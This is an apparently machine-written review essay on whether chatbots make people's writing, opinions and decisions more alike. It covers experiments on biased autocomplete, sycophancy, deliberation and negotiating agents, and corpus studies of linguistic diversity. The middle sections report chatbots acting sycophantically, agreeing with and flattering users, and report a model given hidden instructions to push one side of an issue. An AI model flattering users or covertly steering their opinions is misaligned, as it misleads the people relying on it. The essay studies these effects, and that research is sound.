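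Researchers have begun to follow chatbot users over days or weeks, but mostly to study how people feel about chatbots and their advice. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days about relationship topics, such as setting boundaries and repairing a strained relationship. One group's chatbot had summaries of the earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a questionnaire, and the third's had no information about the user.

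A Google DeepMind team found that repeated use had more effect than personalization on how competent and useful people found the chatbot and how close they felt to it. Personalization did affect how much people disclosed and how receptive they were to advice. Asking the chatbot for advice could also change how willing people said they were to ask other humans for it.

Every group talked to a chatbot, so the random assignment can show the effect of personalization but not of repeated use. The change over five days might partly reflect growing familiarity with the study or the different topic each day. The study also did not measure similarity between users. In the last session, participants considered the AI's suggested uses for a household item, much as in the creativity experiments, but this tested whether they would accept impossible uses.

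Similar advice makes people alike only if they follow it. Akbulut and colleagues cite Luettgau and colleagues' finding that people report following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. To test whether this makes people more alike, researchers could give many people the same problem, such as a quarrel over money, and compare what those with and without a chatbot actually did about it.

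For *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI on a longer trial, in which 981 people were asked to chat with an AI for five minutes a day over 28 days. The conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended. People's preferences about whom to talk to shifted away from humans and towards AI only when conversations turned personal. In open-ended conversations, people decided how much to confide, so those who opened up may already have been starting to like the idea of talking to AI.

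Two shorter experiments by the same team provide better evidence about cause. Participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute conversation with one or the other. People who talked to the AI became more willing to choose it, even if they had originally wanted a human.

This shift in preference doesn't necessarily make anyone more predictable. Someone who always confided in a friend and now turns to a chatbot half the time has become harder to predict. Shi and colleagues did not test whether users' ideas, choices or ways of speaking became more alike.

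The shift could still make people's assisted work more alike across the population by leading them to use chatbots more, even if that use had no effect on what they did alone.

### Fixation, habit and effort

Design fixation is one of several explanations researchers give for why people might remain more alike after they stop using an assistant. Seeing examples limits the alternatives people explore, without their noticing. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes a visual design experiment by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues, in which people who used the image generator Midjourney produced less varied and less original designs than people who used Google Image Search or had no aid. The Midjourney users often imitated elements of the generated images. De Rooij and Biskjaer also liken homogenization to fixation, and suggest that generative AI may amplify it because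 so many people use similar models at the same time.

Fixation explains copying during use better than it explains an effect a month later. It could explain the sponge result only if ChatGPT's uses for other objects limited what students thought of for a sponge several weeks afterwards. And in the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, lasting narrowing appeared in the group that saw strategies but not in the group that saw concrete examples.

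Learned habits fit both experiments better, since people can apply a habit to an object they have never considered. The coached participants may have learned a method, and the students may have learned a way of phrasing answers, which would explain why their answers still shared more strings of characters. A habit of phrasing could leave people's ideas unchanged. Researchers could check this by having readers sort the answers by the use they describe, regardless of wording.

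A third possibility is that people who get used to help try less hard. *A.I. Is Homogenizing Our Thoughts* (Chayka) describes an MIT Media Lab experiment in which more than fifty students wrote essays. Those who used ChatGPT showed less brain activity than the two groups that didn't. *Better Technology Worse* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) studied 219 professional and student artists, most of whom made one illustration without AI and then another with free access to it. The researchers link a drop in quality to a lower return on effort, meaning extra work by the artist improved the result less.

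Both findings concern people who have access to the tool. Without it, effort is worthwhile again, so people have good reason to make that effort unless they have lost the ability. *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis* (Gupta and Shabista, 2026) proposes that AI assistance may cause such a loss and outlines ways to test for it.

If people had lost ability or stopped trying, they should produce fewer or worse ideas when they work alone. On day 7, Liu and colleagues' former ChatGPT users came up with an average of 5.7 different kinds of use, compared with 5.8 for the other students. A month later, the former users averaged 5.4 and the others 4.3. Kumar and colleagues also found no difference in the number of unaided ideas. The only sign of a loss in the uses tasks is the coached group's lower originality, which appeared within minutes, too soon for a skill to have decayed. But five days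 is also a short time for a skill to fade, so these results are weak evidence about people who have relied on a chatbot for years.

Mikeda, in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss*, argues that routine AI use redirects mental effort instead of reducing it. People get more practice at working with the assistant and controlling the surface of a text, but less support for judging whether an idea is original. They might then stop discarding obvious ideas, which would make them more alike even if they produced as many ideas as before. Liu and colleagues' experiment offers a small test of this, because students chose their own most creative idea after each uses task. On day 7, students who had used ChatGPT for five days were not detectably worse at choosing than students who had always worked alone. Their choices fell an average of 1.03 points short of their most novel idea, compared with 0.97 points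 for the other students.

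## Experiments on opinions and decisions

A chatbot that argued for the same view with everyone could bring its users' opinions closer together, but one that reinforced each user's existing view could drive them apart. Suppose two users stand at 2 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and an assistant argues for 6. If each moves a fifth of the way towards 6, they end at 2.8 and 7.6, and the gap between them shrinks from 6 points to 4.8. A sycophantic assistant, which favours the view a user already holds, might instead move each of them a fifth of the way towards the nearer end of the scale, to 1.6 and 8.4, and the gap would grow to 6.8.

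The table also includes an assistant that always argues back, and one that argues for 10 but persuades only the user who already leans toward 10.

| What the assistant does | First user | Second user | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Argues for 6 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| Pulls each user to the nearer end | 1.6 | 8.4 | 6.8 |
| Pulls each user to the far end | 3.6 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Argues for 10, persuades only the second user | 2 | 8.4 | 6.4 |

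Real chatbots probably mix these behaviours. If an assistant gives weight s to the user's nearer end of the scale and the rest to its own position of 6, it pulls the first user towards 6 − 6s and the second towards 6 + 4s. The gap between the users is then 4.8 + 2s, which is smaller than the original gap whenever s is below 0.6. An assistant can therefore be quite sycophantic and still bring the two users closer together.

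### Suggestions with a built-in opinion

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the first large experiment on whether text suggestions change opinions, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The other two got suggestions from GPT-3 whenever they paused. GPT-3 had hidden instructions to argue for social media in one group and against it in the other.

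People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue in a given sentence that social media is good. An assistant critical of social media had an equally large effect in the other direction. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. Overall, the favourable assistant moved attitudes by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19.

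Laziness explains only part of the effect on the posts. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any words the model suggested, and posts that people spent four to six minutes writing still tended to favor the model's position. Only 10% of participants who agreed with that position, and 30% of those who disagreed, thought the suggestions were unbalanced.

Several of the same researchers ran two further experiments with 2,582 people in total. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports that attitudes again moved towards the AI's position, and that warning people about the bias did not help.

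The first of the two experiments tested whether the suggestions work simply by giving people new arguments. The 1,485 participants wrote about standardized tests in education. Some wrote alone, some wrote with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests, and some wrote after reading a list of the model's arguments. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the suggestions moved attitudes by nearly half a point on a five-point scale and that the list had a weaker effect. So writing alongside the suggestions has an effect beyond that of the arguments alone. People may adjust their views to fit what they have just written, or the model's points may simply be fresh in their minds. The experiments can't separate these explanations.

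Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading the suggestions may therefore be enough to change attitudes, but participants chose whether to accept any, so those who accepted none may have differed from the unaided writers to begin with.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had asked for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how each person's views changed. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the model continued the sentence with the claim that the death penalty should be illegal because it breaches the US constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Warning some participants about the bias before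 they wrote did not reduce the shift in their opinions, and neither did telling others straight afterwards. About three-quarters of the people who got suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

The researchers introduced the bias in all three experiments. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong bias to find out what such an assistant could do, and 86% of the complete sentences it suggested took the intended side. An ordinary assistant might favour one side much less often, and we would then expect a smaller effect.

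A shift in the average also doesn't show that people became more alike, since everyone may have moved by the same amount. In the 2023 experiment, the two assisted groups started with similar opinions because they were randomly assigned, and their assistants moved them roughly 0.4 standard deviations apart. Mor Naaman, who worked on all three experiments, told Science News that AI can homogenize people's thoughts as well as their words. Biased suggestions could homogenize thoughts only if many people used assistants with the same bias and those who disagreed with it moved at least as far as those who agreed.

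### The opinions of an undirected chatbot

A chatbot can have a position even if nobody gives it one. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people, recruited to match the UK population in sex and political affiliation, said whether they thought feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded a short statement of their views. The researchers told the model to hold one of the two positions or gave it none.

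Opinions moved towards whichever position the researchers had assigned to the model, but they moved further when the assigned position was that feminism had not gone far enough. The model with no assigned position also moved opinions in that direction. GPT-4o seems to have had a default position on this topic, like the "6" in the example at the start of this section. The experiment covered only one topic and one model, so it can't show how common this is.

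Frantzi and colleagues also used another language model to check each conversation for sycophancy. They found sycophancy in nearly all of the conversations, and it was not associated with changes of opinion. This is weak evidence that sycophancy has no effect, because there were few conversations without it for comparison. A better test would randomly vary the amount of sycophancy.

### Chatting about decisions

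In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) did this with 1,510 people in the United States. Each person faced ten of 30 decision problems, 24 of which involved real money. Participants might decide how much of $3 to send to a stranger, estimate a tax bill, or rate their support for a policy that raised household incomes by $5,000 but caused 10% inflation.

After reading a problem, participants said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or first chatted for about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Each chat began with an editable, pre-written message giving the participant's leaning. In some chats, the researchers had also instructed the chatbot to help people feel confident about their leaning.

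Even without that instruction, the chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and it tended to agree with users and flatter them in all 30 tasks. But it still brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Their average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart without a chat, and chatting reduced that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Both sides moved about equally.

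Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82% wrongly predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push the two sides further apart.

The experts were right that sycophancy pushes in that direction. With the extra instruction, 77% of the chatbot's considerations supported the user's leaning, and the gap was about the same as without any chat. Both results fit the formula above if the ordinary chatbot is below the break-even level of sycophancy and the more sycophantic one is close to it.

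Useful information probably offsets the sycophancy. In tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after they talked to the ordinary chatbot. People who lean one way have also probably thought less about the arguments for the other side, so even a few of those arguments may change their decisions.

An experiment on a much simpler judgement also suggests that disagreement changes more decisions than agreement. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it on 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed and 0.3% of those where it agreed. When a question has only two answers, agreement can make people surer of their choice but can't make the choice more extreme.

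Part of the convergence may be due to confusion, because people confused by a chat may answer more randomly, and random answers also shrink the average difference between two camps. This is a particular problem in the three tasks with only two options. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with a measure of how certain people were about each option, the overall reduction in the gap fell from 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations. But confusion is hard to reconcile with the smaller errors, or with people saying they were more certain of their decisions after chatting. Some of the convergence therefore seems real, but the headline figure may overstate it.

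After the chat, people who leaned in opposite directions were more alike, but each person's choice was harder to predict from their own leaning. If half the people lean each way and the overall spread of choices stays the same, a gap of 1.03 standard deviations means leanings explain about 26% of the variation in choices. After the chat, they explain about 16%. An observer who also knew what the chatbot had said might predict choices better, but the experiment didn't test this.

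Conlon and Schwardmann found little sign that customer preferences would lead companies to offer more sycophantic chatbots outside the experiment. Participants rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. The researchers also sent the ready-made opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All of the models raised more supporting than opposing considerations, but none was as sycophantic as the version with the extra instruction. Participants who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than those who used it less, so heavy users did not seem especially vulnerable.

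### Chatting about policies

The second large experiment of 2026, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), found no such convergence. It compared chatbots with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions competing experts. Organizers ask for the participants' opinions before and after. The experiment used 65 proposals from four of these polls, on subjects such as taxes, climate policy, voting and chatbot behaviour.

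The 4,088 participants, all in the United States, rated proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talked to a chatbot, and then rated them again. Three-quarters discussed the topic with the chatbot, for about ten minutes on average. The rest, the control group, discussed travel. The six chatbots included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Across the proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the deliberative polls, but opinions became more spread out. Discussing a topic with a chatbot raised the standard deviation by 0.11 points for the proposals on taxes, climate and voting and by 0.10 points for those about chatbots, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 points in the deliberative polls.

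The rise is small and uncertain. It was statistically significant when the researchers compared opinions before and after the chat (p < 0.01), but not when they compared the change with that in the control group (p = 0.07). The second comparison matters more because rating the same proposals twice can itself spread answers out. If opinions on a proposal had a standard deviation of 3 points, an increase of 0.1 would be about 3%.

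Hewitt and colleagues also found that the difference between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls. It hardly changed in the chatbot conversations, where it rose by 0.03 points, which could easily be chance. They suggest, but did not test, that a chatbot may be more likely than a group of fellow citizens to tell people what they want to hear. A deliberative poll also differs from a chat in many other ways, including its length and its expert speakers.

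The six models had very similar effects on opinions, although participants liked some of them much better than others. So people who use different companies' chatbots may still be influenced in much the same way, which would make their opinions more likely to converge than if each company's model argued for a different view.

### Why the two results can both be true

The two experiments seem to contradict each other, but they measured different things.

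| | Decisions | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,510 | 4,088 |
| Questions | 30 problems, most with money at stake | 65 proposals, no reward for any answer |
| Comparison | Deciding without a chat | Chatting about travel |
| Measure | Gap between people who lean in opposite directions | Standard deviation of all opinions |
| Result | Gap falls by 0.22 standard deviations | Standard deviation rises by about 0.1 points out of 10 |
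| Probability of such a difference by chance | Below 0.001 | 0.07 |

The gap between two camps' average opinions can shrink while opinions across the whole population spread out. Suppose two people lean against a proposal and rate it 2 and 4, while two others lean in favour and rate it 6 and 8. The camps' averages are 3 and 7, so the gap is 4 points, and the standard deviation of all four ratings is 2.2. After talking to a chatbot, one person in each camp changes sides and the other becomes more extreme. The first camp's ratings are now 1 and 6, and the second's are 4 and 9. The gap has fallen to 3 points, but the standard deviation has risen to 2.9.

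For two camps of equal size and equal internal variance, the relation is

σ² = v + (g / 2)²

where σ is the standard deviation of everyone's opinions, v is the variance within each camp and g is the gap between the camps. In the example, the gap's contribution falls from 4 to 2.25 while v rises from 1 to 6.25. Conlon and Schwardmann make a similar point about their own measure. When most people lean the same way, they note, the gap can widen while the spread across the population falls, or the reverse.

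The two experiments' results would therefore be compatible even if they had used the same questions. If a chatbot gives each person arguments they haven't considered, it may move people in different directions and by different amounts. That could reduce the gap between camps and increase the variety within them.

The questions also differed in how familiar they were. Most participants had presumably never thought about how many counting tasks to do for 25 cents each and had formed a leaning only a moment earlier, whereas many would already have had views on fossil fuels or on giving every adult $1,000 a month in cash. Participants in the decision experiment may also have had more reason to listen to good advice because money was at stake.

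Agreement on questions with right answers is little cause for concern, but it doesn't explain the whole difference. Conlon and Schwardmann found no reliable difference between tasks with a correct answer and tasks that depend on taste, or between moral and other tasks. Their problems did not include the most heated political questions, however, and they warn that sycophancy may have stronger effects on matters of identity. They describe an experiment by Rathje and colleagues on four highly polarized political issues, in which standard chatbots had no effect on attitudes but deliberately sycophantic or critical ones sometimes did. They also describe an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, in which people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot were less willing to repair a quarrel than those whose chatbot had challenged them.

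The evidence for convergence in the decision experiment is stronger than the evidence for divergence in the policy experiment. A short talk with an ordinary chatbot probably brings people with opposing views closer on unfamiliar decisions and changes the spread of political opinions very little. Hewitt and colleagues could add to this evidence by calculating the gap between people who first opposed and people who first supported each proposal, and comparing it with the same gap in the control group. The control group is needed because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time anyway.

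### Chatbots that argue back

The model at the start of this section implies that an assistant that always opposes its user would bring people together fastest. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, tested such an assistant in a study of 83 people preparing to discuss a social issue online. One group used a chatbot that opposed whatever they argued, another used one that supported it, and a third used one that stayed balanced. Each person then discussed the issue with another human.

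People changed their opinions more after talking to the opposing chatbot, but they also trusted it less. Lower trust matters outside an experiment, where users can switch to a more agreeable product. People who had talked to the supportive chatbot used more agreeable expressions with their human partner afterwards, which is carry-over because the chatbot took no part in the second conversation. Both findings need repeating because the groups averaged fewer than 30 people.

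The supportive chatbot's effect also shows that how much people agree in public can differ from how much they agree in private. Two people whose chatbots have confirmed their opposite views might be more polite to each other without being any closer in opinion. Researchers who looked only at their messages could mistake this politeness for convergence.

### Agents that act for their users

When AI agents negotiate or interview on people's behalf, those people's results can become more or less alike without any change in their opinions. In *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, Matz and colleagues' generic agent picked films and books that were more popular than the ones people picked for themselves. Negotiating agents might also make people's results more alike, since a few models would bargain for everyone.

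*Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2026) found no such flattening. Participants wrote instructions for agents that would negotiate with other participants' agents to buy and sell a used 2020 Toyota Camry. A seller who failed to reach a deal could trade the car in for $18,000, and a buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. If two agents settled on $19,000, the buyer gained $3,000 and the seller $1,000. Participants could test their instructions as often as they liked before submitting them.

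The agents' results were, if anything, more spread out than those of people who negotiated the same deal in person. Everyone had the same goal, to gain as much money as possible, so differences in taste can't explain the spread. Some of it comes from chance, because a language model given the same instructions twice may bargain differently. But Imas and colleagues report that about 17% of the variation was explained by personal characteristics of the people who wrote the instructions, such as their gender and personality, although the agents had no information about these characteristics. The researchers call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and expect it to become a new source of inequality.

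Differences in software can have a similar effect. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had AI agents buy and sell real goods for 69 of its employees. Claude interviewed each employee about what to trade and how to bargain, and the answers became the agent's instructions. Some agents ran on Opus, a more capable version of Claude, and others on the smaller Haiku. Opus agents earned $2.68 more per sale and paid $2.45 less per purchase, according to the trade publication Practical Ecommerce.

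In both markets, differences in how well people did persisted or grew. These are separate from differences in what people want. For example, ten people whose agents all bargain for the same car can pay very different prices for identical cars.

Agents can also reduce differences. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports a field experiment that randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then decided whom to hire. The AI's interviews followed a more consistent structure, though the agent still responded to what each applicant said. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, and those hired were no less productive.

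The differences that shrank here were between interviewers, because one AI system replaced many recruiters who each had their own habits. The employer learned more about the applicants as a result. This sameness may even make differences between applicants easier to see, as a standard exam does. Neither study suggests a general rule about agents, since differences between users survive when the agent depends on each user's instructions but disappear when one agent takes over a task that many people used to do in their own way.

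### What happens over many conversations

Almost all of these experiments measured opinions or decisions in a single sitting. The second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues recorded people's opinions weeks before they wrote, but measured the effect of the suggestions right after they finished. The researchers don't know whether the shift lasts or whether repeated use would enlarge it.

Small effects could become large if they accumulate. In the model with users at 2 and 8, if each conversation moved people another fifth of the way, ten conversations with the assistant at 6 would reduce the gap from 6 points to 0.6, and ten with the sycophantic assistant would widen it to 9.6. If people returned to their old opinions between conversations, the gap would be 6 again before each one with either assistant. An experiment with one conversation can't establish whether the effects would accumulate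 or fade.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment comes a little closer to testing repeated use, because participants had several chats in about an hour. The chatbot reduced the gap by 0.18 standard deviations in the first five tasks and by 0.24 in the last five, a difference that could be due to chance. So people did not learn to ignore the chatbot as the hour went on. But each task posed a new problem, so the experiment can't show whether repeated chats about the same problem would move people further.

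Repeated conversations may also change what the chatbot says. A chatbot that remembers earlier chats can infer a user's leanings before she states them, and it could become more sycophantic as it learns more about her. It could also repeat the same few counterarguments, which would have less effect each time she heard them. The experiments with political feeds lasted up to three months, long enough for some of these changes to occur, but feeds don't reply to what users say.

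## What large collections of text show before and after ChatGPT

The experiments on writing and opinions followed people for an hour or, at most, a few weeks. Collections of text cover many years, so researchers can compare what people published before 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, with what they published afterwards. But a collection can become more uniform even if no writer has changed.

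Suppose 100 people each post one story a month on a forum. The stories might become more alike because 30 writers start pasting in chatbot text while the other 70 write as before. All 100 might still write their own stories but pick up a chatbot's habits. Or the 30 most unusual writers might leave and more conventional ones take their place. People's own writing has changed only in the second case, but the stories may look much the same in all three.

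Machine text can even make a collection more varied for a while. If a share a of the texts comes from a machine, the variance of a stylistic feature across the whole collection is

σ² = (1 − a)v₁ + av₂ + a(1 − a)d²

where v₁ is the variance among human texts, v₂ the variance among machine texts, and d the difference between the two averages. Let v₁ be 1 and v₂ be 0.5. If machines write 30% of the texts and both averages are the same, the variance falls to 0.85. If the averages differ by 1, it rises to 1.06, because the collection now contains two distinct styles. It drops to 0.76 once machines write 80%. So even a steady increase in machine writing can push the measured variety first up and then down.

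### How much new text comes from machines

Enough of the web is now written by AI to make this a practical problem. In the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran detection software on about 490,000 English-language webpages archived since 2021. In a sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs that AI had written or heavily edited them. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, more than a third did.

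Before ChatGPT, the detection software flagged about 1% of pages on .com sites as AI-written. Nearly all of those were presumably false alarms, so they give a rough measure of how often the software wrongly flags a page. By early 2026 it flagged 9% of .com pages and 5% of .org pages, but still only about 1% of pages on university and government sites.

Bestvater and colleagues also found that long dashes had become about twice as common as in 2023, and sentences like "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly three times as common. Because so many recent pages are machine-generated, we can't learn much about how people write from either increase.

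### Variation in stories, news and research

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, looked for a change in the variety of writing, using more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets. Three of the datasets show change over time: 318,490 stories from a Reddit forum for creative writing, 379,583 local news articles from the website Patch, and 80,238 abstracts of computer science preprints. For each month, the researchers measured how much the texts differed in complexity, using five features. Four describe vocabulary, and the fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words.

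Variance declined after ChatGPT's release in all three datasets. It had shown no clear trend before then in the Reddit stories. In the abstracts, it had already been falling for years, and it then fell more than twice as fast. The decline after the release was least certain for the news articles (p = 0.049).

Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), a summary for journalists, describes a sharp drop in variability when ChatGPT appeared, but only the Patch articles show a statistically clear drop then. Because writers adopted ChatGPT over months, a sudden drop is hard to attribute to it, and a change in Patch's editing or mix of articles could have caused the drop.

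Sourati and colleagues then tested whether the share of AI-written text in earlier months helped predict the variance in later ones. It did for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not for the news articles. The Reddit result is fragile because the test looks back over 20 months, which means fitting 41 coefficients to only 62 months of data. Some of the vocabulary features also depend on text length, so the variance could fall just because stories had become more uniform in length.

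The monthly figures combine human and machine text, so they can't show whether the human part changed. The researchers had already classified each text as human or machine, so they could calculate the variance among the human texts alone, and then among authors who posted both before and after the release. This would help separate the explanations.

### What chatbot editing does to a text

Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The prompts were ordinary requests, such as to rephrase the text or correct its grammar. The researchers report that the rewriting reduced the variance in complexity by 21% to 50%.

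But the drop was smaller when Gemini rephrased the stories, and could have been due to chance. When Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, their variance rose by 23%. The test also had no human editors for comparison, and a human copy-editor who worked through 1,000 stories might make them more uniform too.

The rewritten texts seemed to keep their meaning, since 87% of the similarity scores between original and rewrite were above 0.95. But Liu and Shu showed with Reddit comments that a high score can be misleading. Four members of Sourati's team also compared 20 pairs of stories and judged nearly all of them very similar. That is some evidence that the rewrites kept the general content, though Abdulhai and colleagues found that models asked only to correct grammar often changed an essay's argument.

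### Uniform style and hidden authors

The same project examined how much a text reveals about its author. The researchers used speeches by members of the US Congress, students' essays, Facebook posts and written reactions to news stories, all by people whose age, politics, personality or values they knew from other sources. They trained classifiers to guess these traits from the original texts, then applied the classifiers to versions that language models had rewritten.

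The table gives the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that takes account of both missed cases and false alarms.

| Trait | Original text | Rewritten text | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 |

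Most of the classifiers' scores fell by only about six points, but they had not been far above chance to begin with. Rewriting removed 36% of the classifiers' advantage over random guessing for gender, 52% for moral values and 85% for age group. After rewriting, the classifiers also more often mistook Republicans for Democrats and younger speakers for older ones.

Writing can therefore become more uniform while each writer becomes harder to identify from it. Suppose Ana always opens her emails with "Hiya" and Ben opens his with "Dear all". Someone who knows their habits can predict the greeting each will use and can tell from a greeting which of them wrote the email. Then both start using an assistant that opens every email with "I hope you are well". Now even a stranger can predict the greeting, but nobody can tell from it whether Ana or Ben wrote the email.

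Entropy can express the difference. The information that a greeting carries about its author is

I = H(greeting) − H(greeting | author)

where the second term is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the author. If Ana and Ben send equally many emails, this is 1 − 0 = 1 bit before the assistant and 0 − 0 = 0 bits afterwards. Ana's greeting was perfectly predictable from her own history all along. What has changed is that nobody needs her history any more.

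It is less clear how much information about the author the rewriting removes. The classifiers were trained on unedited writing, so they might recover some accuracy if researchers trained them on edited texts. Sourati and colleagues also checked whether known links between words and traits survived the rewriting, and counted a link as lost when it was no longer statistically significant. By that rule the link between extraversion and pronouns was lost, although the correlation only fell from 0.064 to 0.055. The link between gender and negative emotion words weakened much more, from 0.25 to 0.09 standard deviations, while the link between neuroticism and those words was as strong as before.

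### More varied words, less varied ideas

Texts can converge in meaning as well as style. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements from 372,793 applicants to US universities, some written before ChatGPT's release and some after. The later essays used more varied words, but the sentences within each essay were closer in meaning, and so were different applicants' essays. For example, ten applicants might all describe how an injury taught them resilience, while using a richer vocabulary than earlier applicants did.

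In people's own writing, varied words tend to go with varied ideas. Moon and colleagues found that this link was weaker or even reversed in text written by language models. Readers still seem to rely on it, because they rated the later essays as more creative, and the greater variety of words explained the higher ratings. This held even when raters considered many essays together, which suggests that seeing more assisted work may not help readers notice the sameness.

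The applicants are different each year, so the essays can't show that any individual changed. The shifts were strongest among minority applicants, and an earlier version of the paper, *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, specifies racial and linguistic minorities. Chatbots may not be the only reason, because the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions in June 2023, which could have changed what these applicants wrote about. At one selective college, low-income students were more likely to submit AI-written essays, according to Times Higher Education's *Low-income students more likely to submit AI admissions essays* (2026). If that is right, an admissions office that marks down essays for sounding alike could penalize the applicants with the least access to other help.

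Moon and colleagues also ran three experiments, partly with applicants from the same population, in which AI use produced the same combination of more varied words and less varied ideas. This makes a chatbot effect more credible, because it shows that AI can cause the pattern in assisted essays. But the experiments don't show how much of the change in real applications came from AI, or how the applicants would write without it.

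### Forty-four years of conference papers

A study of research papers seems to contradict the findings above. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) analysed the full text of 14,262 papers published from 1982 to 2026 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Vocabulary became more varied. A measure of variety that allows for text length rose by 19% between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026, a larger change than between any earlier pair of three-year periods. The researchers conclude that the prose did not become more uniform and that their results contradict those of Sourati and colleagues.

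The two sets of results can both be right. The main vocabulary measures describe the variety of words within each paper, while Sourati and colleagues measured how much texts differ from one another. In Sourati's data, average complexity also rose while the differences between texts shrank. The admissions essays show that a wider vocabulary can accompany a narrower range of ideas. So a rich vocabulary in each paper is weak evidence that the papers have stayed different from one another.

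Kosch and colleagues have one measure that compares papers directly. They repeatedly drew 25 papers from each year and counted the four-word phrases that appeared in at least two of them. These phrases averaged 0.39% of the total from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39% in 2026. ChatGPT can't have started the increase, because authors submitted the 2021 papers in September 2020. Authors could first have used it for the 2024 conference. The conference also replaced its page limit in 2021 and has nearly tripled in size since 2022, bringing in many new authors.

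An early version of this analysis wrongly showed shared phrasing declining in recent years because the software was counting the publisher's copyright notice, which appeared in most of the papers sampled from 2020 but few from 2019. Studies of large text collections can easily mistake such changes in how papers are produced for changes in how people write.

The strongest sign that the prose changed comes from function words, such as "of" and "across", which carry almost no subject matter. Given one paper from 2021–2023 and one from 2024–2026, a classifier using only these words would correctly pick the later one 86% of the time. For a similar split at 2014, the figure was 58%. So the style changed unusually fast, and new research topics can't easily explain it. But a whole field can change its style quickly without its members becoming more alike.

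Some of the narrowing in science may be in what researchers choose to study. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and linked the adoption of AI to a 4.6% smaller range of topics. Their definition of AI includes decades of machine learning for data analysis as well as chatbots. These data-analysis methods work best where data are plentiful, which could draw researchers to the same questions even if they never used a chatbot to write.

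### The same favourite words in many languages

The words a chatbot overuses are easier to trace than its style. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, identified these words by cutting news sentences from 2020 and 2021 in half, having GPT-4.1-mini complete them, and comparing the model's endings with the real ones. In 100,000 English sentences, the word "emphasize" appeared in 16 of the human endings and 5,180 of the model's. The model also overused verbs with a similar meaning in 24 of the 34 languages, which include Chinese, Finnish and Turkish.

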